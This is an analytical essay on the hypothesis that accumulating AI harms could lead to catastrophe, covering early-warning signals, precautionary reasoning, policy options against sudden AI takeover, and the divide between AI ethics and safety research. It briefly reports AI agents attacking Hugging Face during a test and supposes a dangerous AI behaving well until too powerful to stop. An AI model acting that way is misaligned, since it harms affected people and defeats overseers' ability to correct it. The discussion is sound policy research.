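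The most encouraging evidence from human societies comes from the Pueblo peoples of what is now the south-western United States. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used tree rings to count the trees people felled for building each year over eight centuries. In that time, the societies went through five transformations in how they lived, built and worshipped. Autocorrelation and variance rose for decades before four of them. The researchers estimated about a 0.4 percent chance of finding such a pattern of rising autocorrelation by luck.

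The exception was the final transformation, the most complete collapse of the five, when the remaining farming population left the Four Corners area. The signals before it were erratic. The researchers suggest that the data may have been too noisy or that this collapse was different in kind. Tree-felling is also an indirect measure of social stability, and nobody has centuries of data on societies that use AI.

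Warning signs worked less well in stock markets. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, examined three American and two European markets and found no critical slowing down before major crashes, although variance did rise. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, they found 16 strong rises in variability. Nine came between three months and five years before a crisis, and the other seven were false alarms. They argue that markets probably crashed because shocks grew larger, not because the markets were approaching a threshold.

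Scheffer and colleagues also mention that once traders discover a predictable pattern in a market, they profit from it and so remove it. People, unlike lakes, react to forecasts, so a public warning that a bank is fragile could itself start a run on it.

Even in lakes, the classic example of systems with thresholds, abrupt shifts are often unpredictable outside experiments. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton in nine lakes and found few shifts of the kind that critical slowing down should precede. Most of the warning signals it tested did no better than chance.

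Some of the successes may also be misleading. A system can collapse through a run of bad luck, and the bad luck can look like a warning in hindsight. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) demonstrates this with simulated systems that collapsed by chance. Researchers who study only societies that collapsed risk the same error, so they need to check whether the signals also appeared in societies that survived.

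*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with ten beehives. Five had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing hives, but they also rose in healthy ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, variance in daily temperature data scored 0.32 and autocorrelation scored 0.48. A fall in average temperature scored 0.57.

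In Proverbio and colleagues' simulations, the signals became detectable only after about 1,600 days, but infested colonies can collapse within one or two years. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports experiments in which warning time shrank as conditions changed faster. If AI changes society quickly, a clear signal might arrive too late to be useful.

Making a test more sensitive produces more false alarms. In simulations from *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a test based on variance that caught 90 percent of approaching shifts had a false-alarm rate of 49 percent. If it were used on 100 countries, five of which were approaching a threshold, it would on average flag 4.5 of those five and about 47 of the other 95. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine, and governments would soon learn to ignore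 the test.

### Is accumulation too complex to track?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the combined effects of many small AI harms are too complex and unpredictable to follow, and that her hypothesis therefore has little practical use. She replies that the complexity is "actually a key advantage". Because the hypothesis includes the connections between parts of society, it can help people decide what to monitor, including thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of instability. She accepts that such monitoring needs a lot of development, and thinks the paperclip story is simple only because it leaves out how AI interacts with society.

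This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A realistic description of a system can still be useless for monitoring it, and the objector doubts that anyone can do the monitoring Kasirzadeh proposes. If researchers can't reliably predict which of ten beehives will collapse, they are unlikely to do better with the whole world. Kasirzadeh gives no threshold values and lists how to identify early warning signals as an open question.

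But monitoring can be useful without predicting when a collapse will happen. A doctor can't say when a patient will have a heart attack but can still measure and treat high blood pressure. Governments could similarly measure whether hospitals and banks are becoming less able to cope with shocks. The objection is therefore strong against forecasting a collapse but much weaker against measuring resilience. It also doesn't affect whether the accumulative hypothesis is true, since harms could accumulate even if nobody could track them.

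### What people could measure now

AI incident databases already exist, but their totals also rise with press attention. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in epidemiology, where uncertain diagnoses obscure the signs of a coming epidemic. It would be better to track a fixed sample of, say, 200 hospitals and record every serious AI error in them each year. For each error, researchers would note how long it took to fix and whether it caused a failure elsewhere. Failures elsewhere matter most for the accumulative hypothesis, which depends on harms making one another worse.

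Stress tests measure resilience more directly. Vredenburgh notes that since the financial crisis, central banks have used them to estimate whether banks could still meet their obligations after a sudden shock. In the example of the ten banks, a regulator could have asked how many withdrawals of $12 billion the banks could meet at the same time. They could have met eight when each bank held $10 billion, two when each held $3 billion and none when each held $1 billion. The regulator could have seen the danger in the fall from eight to two, while customers were still getting their money.

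Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop such tests for AI's effects on society. A hospital could begin by running a department without AI for a day, with the system on standby in case patients were at risk. It would be more informative to simulate every hospital in a region losing the same AI supplier at once, because hospitals that could each cope if only they lost AI might all be counting on the same neighbours for help. Such exercises cost money and reveal little about shocks that nobody thought to include.

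Measuring recovery times takes less preparation, because outages happen anyway. Officials could record how long hospitals, payment systems and airports take to return to normal, and compare outages of similar size. For disinformation, researchers could survey the same people repeatedly after a false story spreads and measure how long most of those who believed it take to accept a correction. If that took two weeks in 2027 and two months for a similar story in 2032, people would be recovering more slowly from deception. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes of the slowdown, such as a bitter election.

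### Readings that would count against the hypothesis

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, institutions that rely heavily on AI should take longer to recover from shocks of a given size, and their failures should spread to other institutions more often. A ten-year study of 20 countries would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis if it found that the countries that adopted the most AI recovered as quickly as before, did as well in joint stress tests and kept failures from spreading.

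Having few incidents wouldn't be enough to rule out a nearby threshold, because the ten banks also had no failures while their reserves ran down. Falling variance wouldn't be enough either. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) shows that some systems fluctuate less, and with less autocorrelation, as a sudden shift becomes likely. Recovery times and stress tests are harder to misread in this way.

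If cyberattacks grew much larger but societies recovered from attacks of any given size as quickly as before, AI would be increasing the hazard without making society more vulnerable. That would be evidence against the erosion of resilience that Kasirzadeh's hypothesis describes, though a large enough attack could still be disastrous.

Researchers would need to agree beforehand on what result would count as a failure of the hypothesis. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss ten good years as one of the dips in Kasirzadeh's graph. Researchers might agree, for example, that the hypothesis has failed for hospitals if AI use doubles over the decade but recovery times don't lengthen by at least a tenth.

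## What each pathway requires of policy

To prevent a sudden takeover, governments could concentrate on the few organisations able to build the most powerful AI. Preventing a slow build-up of harm would require them to watch a huge number of ordinary uses of AI, most of which look harmless on their own. Some measures would reduce both dangers, but others would reduce one and increase the other.

### Kasirzadeh's tiered framework

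Kasirzadeh proposes central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of sector monitors. Her tiered framework combines the two and builds on existing regulators. Under central control, countries would jointly monitor advanced AI development, hold developers to strict protocols and agree in advance how to respond to an emergency.

She wants to solve what she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". Different experts assess social, catastrophic and existential risks with different methods and vocabulary, so harm can build up unnoticed in the gaps between their assessments.

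Suppose a hospital plans to deal with an AI failure by phoning extra staff. The phone company plans to use backup equipment that needs mains electricity, and the grid operator plans to phone its engineers. Each plan works if only that organisation's AI fails, so three separate regulators might approve all three. But if the organisations share an AI supplier and it fails, the phone company may have no power for its backup equipment, because the grid operator can't phone its engineers, and the hospital can't reach its staff. Regulators who compared the plans could see in advance that they depend on each other.

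Sharing data doesn't by itself reduce any harm, so they would also need someone with the authority to make one of the organisations change its plan. Kasirzadeh doesn't say who would have this authority.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works best for computer chips. Like enriched uranium, the chips that developers use to train the largest models are scarce and very hard to make. But anyone who obtains the file of a finished model can copy it. Countries can also give up nuclear weapons without giving up much that their citizens use every day, which isn't true of AI.

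*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* supports a similar division of labour. The defences it describes against a sudden loss of control apply mainly during development, such as halting work on a model that is close to automating AI research. A gradual loss of control is harder to prevent at that stage because it results from AI that is good at many tasks, which people want. Most defences against it therefore come later and involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

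### Six measures compared

| Measure | Effect on the decisive pathway | Effect on the accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power | Could delay a dangerous system | Little effect on AI already in use |
| A pause on stronger models | Gives safety researchers time | Prevents some new harms while existing ones continue |
| Open model weights | Spread dangerous abilities permanently | Reduce dependence on a few suppliers but help criminals |
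| Stronger infrastructure | Makes a takeover harder, perhaps only slightly | Directly increases resilience |
| Labour and income policy | Little direct effect | Reduces hardship and unrest |
| Limits on concentrated power | Make it harder for one system to control everything, but may mean more developers | Reduce shared points of failure and the risk of dictatorship |

Governments could track advanced chips, restrict how buyers use them or ban the most powerful ones. They would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, because better methods reduce how much a dangerous model needs. If the limit starts at a tenth of what such a model needs, and that need falls by two-thirds each year, somebody could build the model within the limit after a little over two years.

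A pause needs a clear boundary, which is hard to draw. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider allowing current systems and banning stronger ones, but they expect the line to be fuzzy. A ban on all machine learning would have a clearer boundary but be far more costly. Whether a pause covers research also matters. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred warn that if governments banned only the use of advanced AI, companies could keep improving it in private. Much more capable systems would then arrive all at once when the ban ended, raising the risk of both takeover and mass unemployment.

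Open weights are a model's internal numbers, which its developer publishes so that anyone can run the model. A hospital with its own copy could keep working if its supplier went bankrupt. But criminals can run a copy and remove its safeguards, so the argument for openness weakens as models become more dangerous.

Infrastructure offers several chances to limit harm. If developers can't stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, a power company can still improve its defences, and if those fail, it can restrict the damage to one region. These precautions also work against ordinary criminals, so they are useful even if both hypotheses are wrong, though a superintelligence might get past all of them.

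### Who controls the controllers?

Central control requires someone strong enough to enforce it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. A similar treaty for AI could leave a few governments with the only advanced systems. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that leaders might ban further AI development to protect their own position. If those leaders used the AI they already had to make their rule permanent, controls meant to prevent an existential catastrophe would have helped cause a different one.

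Spreading advanced AI among more developers can increase the risk that one of their systems takes over. If each developer independently had a 2 percent chance of building such a system, the risk would be 2 percent with one developer and about 18 percent with ten.

But several powerful AI systems might also restrain one another, as Dung suggested. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose each superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. With only one, humanity has a 50 percent chance of survival. With many, about half are aligned, and if they bargain peacefully with the rest, humanity survives with about half the world's resources. Most people would prefer that to an even chance of getting all the resources or going extinct.

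The result depends heavily on peaceful bargaining, and the systems might fight instead. Cappelen and colleagues don't claim to know which situation is safer.

Governments could reduce the conflict by separating the use of AI from control over its development. Many people could use a powerful model through its developer, while inspectors from several countries checked how the developer trained it. No country could use the emergency powers alone. But the developer would still possess the model, and inspectors might struggle to stop the developer from cooperating with its own government.

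### A hundred small risks

Regulators usually judge one product or project at a time, which may not work for harms that accumulate. Philosophers have examined this difficulty in debates about precautionary principles, which are rules for dealing with uncertain dangers. In Vredenburgh's rough version, decision-makers should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of causing very serious harm. Such principles appeal partly because people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

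A rule against anything that could cause a catastrophe would forbid almost everything. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains that most defenders of the principle therefore accept some trade-offs, by overlooking small differences in risk or setting a threshold.

Suppose a government sets a risk threshold of 1 percent for each use of AI and reviews 100 uses, each of which independently adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. All of them pass, but together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The eleventh use takes the total above 1 percent, although it is no more dangerous than the first.

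If the danger comes from how uses of AI interact, reviewing each use separately could miss it completely. Suppose no use is risky alone, but every pair adds a 0.002 percent chance of catastrophe. A hundred uses make 4,950 pairs, with a total risk of about 9.4 percent. Even a reviewer who considered how the last use interacted with the other 99 would find that it added only 0.2 percent.

Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that precautionary principles are effective only if they constrain a series of choices over time. She thinks that even then they invite procrastination, because their thresholds are vague and people often ignore risks they have already taken. For example, suppose a government approved ten uses a year, each carrying a 0.1 percent risk, and restarted its count each January. It would never record a yearly risk above 1 percent, but over ten years the total risk would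 be 9.5 percent.

Resetting the count makes some sense after a dangerous experiment ends safely, because that risk is over, but much less sense for AI that banks and hospitals still use, because any damage to their resilience remains.

Vredenburgh applies the problem to both pathways, because each slightly more advanced model also adds only a little to the chance of a takeover. The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge one choice or the whole series. A new medical AI has large benefits and a tiny risk, so the principle probably favours using it if that choice is judged alone, but may call for caution if a thousand such decisions are judged together. She doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given their short-term thinking about climate change.

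Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but they think an ideal decision-maker could solve it by considering how each choice affects later ones. Each year of AI development makes further development more likely. Suppose this year's projects carry a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, and a later round would carry 9 percent. If approving this year's projects raises the chance of the later round from 50 to 80 percent, it raises the total risk from 4.5 to about 7.7 percent. The projects should then fail a 1 percent risk limit, even though they would pass it if judged alone.

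They add that a steadily rising risk must eventually exceed whatever level the principle allows. Governments should impose a ban at that point, even if it is hard in practice to tell when they have reached it.

This answers the philosophical objection well but helps a regulator much less, because a regulator can't act on a trigger that nobody can recognise. A government could instead set a cruder limit that it can measure, such as allowing no more than 30 percent of a region's hospitals to depend on the same AI supplier. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but everyone could see when a hospital's contract would break it.

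### Relying on accidents

Even a well-chosen limit needs political support. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a ban on more powerful AI could come about in three ways. People might come to support it through careful reflection, as they did with the abolition of slavery, or because AI systems persuade them. Accidents might also frighten governments into cooperating.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody demands a ban, and research continues. In 2040 a stronger AI gets past that technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have stopped the research in time. They therefore recommend "accident leveraging", using accidents or near-accidents to win support for a ban.

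Few accidents would prompt a ban. A small one may not persuade anyone, while a very large one is unlikely and might leave nobody able to respond. AI must also be clearly responsible, and the cause must not look easy to fix. The attack on Hugging Face has not led to a ban. It was clearly the work of AI, but it was provoked in part by a flaw in a test, which people can fix.

Sterri and Skjelbred interpret accident leveraging as a proposal to let accidents happen, and doubt that this is morally permissible. They also fear that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, in which case no useful accident would come first. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to be ready to use an accident to bring about effective policy.

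Vredenburgh considers a regulator who deliberately leaves safety rules weak in the hope that an accident will lead to a ban. On some moral views, the regulator wrongly uses the victims as a mere means of saving others. A regulator who weakened the rules only to promote economic growth might avoid this objection, but then humanity would need luck to get an accident of the right size. On the accumulative pathway, a useful accident may also come too late, as in her example of the banks.

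Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions around the world might demand a ban on advanced AI research. On this view, unemployment benefits and a basic income could be counterproductive, because people who suffer less may not mobilise. Sterri and Skjelbred also suggest that speeding up automation might help in the short run.

This strategy would deliberately increase one of the harms on the accumulative pathway to reduce the risk of a takeover. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian parties, make wars more likely and lead skilled people to misuse AI. They still think a slower approach would fail to win lasting support.

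Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field. Their nearest case is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Discontented American workers would also have little influence over China. Withholding income support would therefore cause hardship, might not lead to a ban, and could weaken the institutions needed to enforce one.

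### Current laws and frameworks

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks.

A Code of Practice helps developers comply. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the code lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It selects risks partly by whether they are "compounding or cascading" and whether they are hard to reverse, both of which matter on the accumulative pathway.

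However, each developer assesses its own models, so it may find that its chatbot rarely misleads people but not know how many other chatbots mislead the same people. The Act also regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring software. Kasirzadeh traces this approach to an older style of regulation in which officials score each activity as high, medium or low risk. Officials who score activities this way can overlook the danger that many low-risk activities pose together.

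The EU law closest to her network of monitors is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It lets European supervisors directly oversee technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on. This addresses shared dependence, but only in the financial sector.

AI companies' safety frameworks focus on what a single model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists three areas of agreement: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Tests for these abilities could provide warning of a takeover but would reveal little about a gradual collapse caused by many weaker systems.

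The newest proposal comes from Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that countries must urgently agree that humans should always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

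Independent checks and human intervention mainly address individual dangerous systems. Incident reporting could help with accumulation if someone compared reports from different companies and sectors. For example, an investigator might find that errors in ten hospitals and three banks all came from the same model.

Human control over each AI system wouldn't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. A company might be able to switch off its AI at any time but never do so, because it would lose business to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough either, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. They call for research on how to protect human influence and measure its loss.

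### Measures that help on both pathways

Better computer security and manual backups for hospitals, banks and power grids are worth having on either hypothesis. They would make an ordinary cyberattack less damaging and leave a hostile AI fewer easy targets. Governments should also employ experts who can investigate AI without depending on its developers, because they would need such people to recognise either a deceptive model or a dangerous dependence on a shared supplier. Incident reports would give these experts cases to investigate.

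Preventing gradual harm can also reduce the risk of a takeover. In the earlier example with invented figures, halving the 30 percent chance of severe erosion would reduce existential risk by about 0.8 percentage points. More than half of this reduction would come from better oversight of superintelligence.

Income support for people who lose their jobs is also worthwhile. It does little to prevent an AI takeover directly, but it relieves hardship now and may prevent some of the unrest that would make governments less able to cooperate. It might weaken support for a ban, but this possibility is too speculative to outweigh the benefits.

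A long pause and strict limits on computing power are harder to justify on the accumulative hypothesis alone, because they leave most existing harms in place and could concentrate power. The case for them depends mainly on how likely an AI takeover is and whether several countries can share the enforcement. Governments could prepare for both measures now by tracking advanced chips and agreeing on inspections, before deciding whether to stop development.

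## Whether the accumulative view joins AI ethics and AI safety

Most people who study AI's present harms work in AI ethics, and most who study how AI could destroy humanity work in AI safety. Governments would need advice from both fields to guard against both pathways. Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative hypothesis can bring the fields together, because under that hypothesis the harms that AI ethics researchers study could cause the catastrophe that AI safety researchers try to prevent.

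### How the fields differ

AI safety and AI ethics both took shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). AI safety grew out of writing on superintelligence by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and first focused on making AI do what people intend. AI ethics drew on older research into how algorithms affect society, and grew quickly once AI systems in use began to cause visible harm. A safety researcher might try to trick a model into ignoring its training, while an ethics researcher might interview people who were refused loans by software.

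AI ethics and AI safety researchers also publish in different places. AI ethics has two main conferences of its own, while AI safety has no conference exclusively for its work, and its researchers often release new work as preprints and blog posts (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*).

Kasirzadeh gives an example of the split between AI ethics and AI safety. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher. He said hers were not "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of Gebru's concerns could become existentially serious in combination.

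Kasirzadeh suggests that AI ethics and AI safety drifted apart partly because writers on superintelligence had AI agents in mind, whereas ethics researchers studied many other kinds of system. Prominent writers on existential risk also often subscribe to longtermism or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some ethics researchers consider these views irrelevant or objectionable.

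Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between the two fields using 6,442 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Most of the links between the fields also go through a few people, with the best-connected 1 percent of researchers appearing in 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains that join the two.

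The 58 percent figure fell only to 53 percent when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, so most of the concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. The division is real, but 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already hurting. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Roytburg and Miller also describe the reverse complaint, that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

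In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items presenting AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and serious those outcomes were.

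In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The rating for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points, when it should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In the third experiment the increases were 0.25 and 0.12 points, although the smaller one was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

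The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

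These experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias and job losses, at least in the short run. But a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a foundation with $10 million has to choose how much to spend on each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

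There is little evidence that talk of extinction has distracted institutions from present harms. One version of the charge is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. The paper also questions whether more investment must mean less attention to present harms, since companies worry about any harm that damages their brands.

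Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety researchers who want public support have a practical reason to care about present harms, whether or not those harms add up to a catastrophe.

### Kasirzadeh's case for joining the fields

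Kasirzadeh claims that social harms can compound into an existential catastrophe. Separate assessments could miss this because of the risk fragmentation problem, so she wants researchers and regulators to address social and existential risks together. She calls the traditional separation "epistemically unsound", meaning that it gives a false picture of where existential risk comes from.

She also expects methods to transfer between the fields. Ethics researchers wanted models whose decisions people could understand, so that someone refused a loan could find out why. Safety researchers now examine the inner workings of much larger models, partly to detect dangerous aims. Progress on either problem might help with the other.

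The argument depends on the claim that AI harms compound across a whole society, which nobody has yet shown. Even if they do, most researchers could go on specialising. One team of engineers can design a car's brakes and another its steering, as long as somebody tests the whole car. The argument supports having a group of people study the connections between harms, and very few people do this now.

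Kasirzadeh goes further and asks for "equal attention" to how social risks compound and to how superintelligence could fail. A connection alone doesn't justify equal attention, which would depend on how large each danger is and how much it would shrink with more research.

### Earlier proposals

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two factions "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their shared interest in AI could reconcile them. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) thought it was a mistake to see near-term and long-term concerns as disconnected.

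In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) blamed some of the conflict on the words "near-term" and "long-term", which combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not require it to come soon.

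Separating these questions also reveals that the long-term effects of existing AI have been neglected. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether today's algorithms could make inequality irreversibly worse. This is close to the accumulative hypothesis, though they don't describe a collapse.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the two sides cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but not on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about through such an agreement. With AI, one person may worry about today's voters and another about a regime that could fix its values in place forever, but both can support limits on AI that manipulates citizens.

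Stix and Maas also had historical reasons for wanting a united front. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, and their openness helped policymakers discuss the research sensibly. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003, which left their field with a crude popular image. Stix and Maas admit that the kind of agreement they propose has weaknesses. It may break down when circumstances change, and it may produce only vague principles, such as that developers should be responsible.

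The accumulative hypothesis adds questions that ethics and safety researchers can investigate together, such as whether distrust of officials slows a city's recovery from a cyberattack. An ethics researcher may know how to measure the distrust, and a safety researcher may know how to simulate the attack. But this basis for cooperation is less secure than the one Stix and Maas propose. If AI harms fade before they can compound, researchers will lose much of their reason for the joint work, while an agreement to limit manipulation would survive.

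Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already called their work on AI as an existential risk factor a "bridge" between present harms and existential risk. Because their account doesn't depend on a collapse, it may be a better basis for cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety than the accumulative view.

### What the connection cannot settle

A biased lending algorithm wrongs the people it turns away, whether or not it contributes to extinction. Kasirzadeh doesn't deny this, but a funder who valued ethics research only for preventing extinction might drop work on lending bias after learning that such bias does not compound. Funders can avoid this mistake by counting the harm itself and then adding whatever it contributes to a larger catastrophe.

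Kasirzadeh concedes in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications, which limits how much of AI ethics her hypothesis can connect to AI safety. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled the risks that papers discuss, they used "bias in automated decision-making" 843 times, compared with 127 times for erosion of civic discourse and social justice, 85 for damage to communities of knowledge, and 19 for polarisation. The last three harms most directly affect a society's ability to respond to a crisis, but they are a small part of what the field studies. Bias could also weaken society, for instance by making people distrust the courts.

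Other ethics researchers reject the idea of AI existential risk altogether, so they gain little from hearing that their subject is part of it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 paper which argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that the systems in use often lack. That argument is harder to defend now that a large group of AI agents has attacked a company during a test. Other critics object to longtermism, and more capable AI will not change their minds. They could still accept Kasirzadeh's weaker claim about a global catastrophe, which gives no special weight to the distant future.

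Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that merging the two communities or their worldviews may be neither feasible nor desirable, because independent groups can pursue different ideas. They would rather find problems that both fields need to solve. For instance, some methods for making language models produce less toxic text have also biased them against marginalised groups, and researchers from both fields can work on that together without discussing extinction.

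Agreeing about causes would not settle how to divide money, either. Suppose everyone accepts that distrust makes an AI takeover more likely. Suppose also, with invented figures, that spending $1 million on restoring trust would cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points and save 5,000 people from fraud, while spending it on oversight of powerful AI would cut the risk by 0.003 points and help nobody today. Two researchers could accept these figures and still favor different projects if one gives more weight to people alive now and the other to future generations.

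### Are the fields moving closer?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They had an AI model judge how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns, and checked 272 of the judgments themselves. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged. Of the rest, only 59 combined the two fields' concerns, while 72 set them side by side and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

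Much of the disengagement is ordinary specialisation, since a paper on bias in facial recognition doesn't need to mention superintelligence. More worryingly, only six of the 163 papers that did engage considered whether individually safe AI systems are also safe together, a topic that includes failures with a common cause. That is close to the central question of the accumulative hypothesis.

AI ethics and AI safety show some signs of converging. The wording of papers in the two fields has become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the growing similarity may partly come from researchers' use of generative AI, which makes scientific writing more uniform.

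The fields also now share a venue, the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly from its 2026 meeting. Researchers of all backgrounds agreed that studying people directly produces valuable evidence about AI's harms. But technical researchers tended to value such studies less, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. People who attend a mixed conference are probably more open to the other field than most, so the gap elsewhere may be wider. Roytburg and Miller note that even the association's call for papers has tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

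None of this shows whether researchers from the two fields work together more than they used to. Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1 percent combines the years from 2020 to 2025. Calculating it for each year would show whether the share of collaborations within one field is falling.
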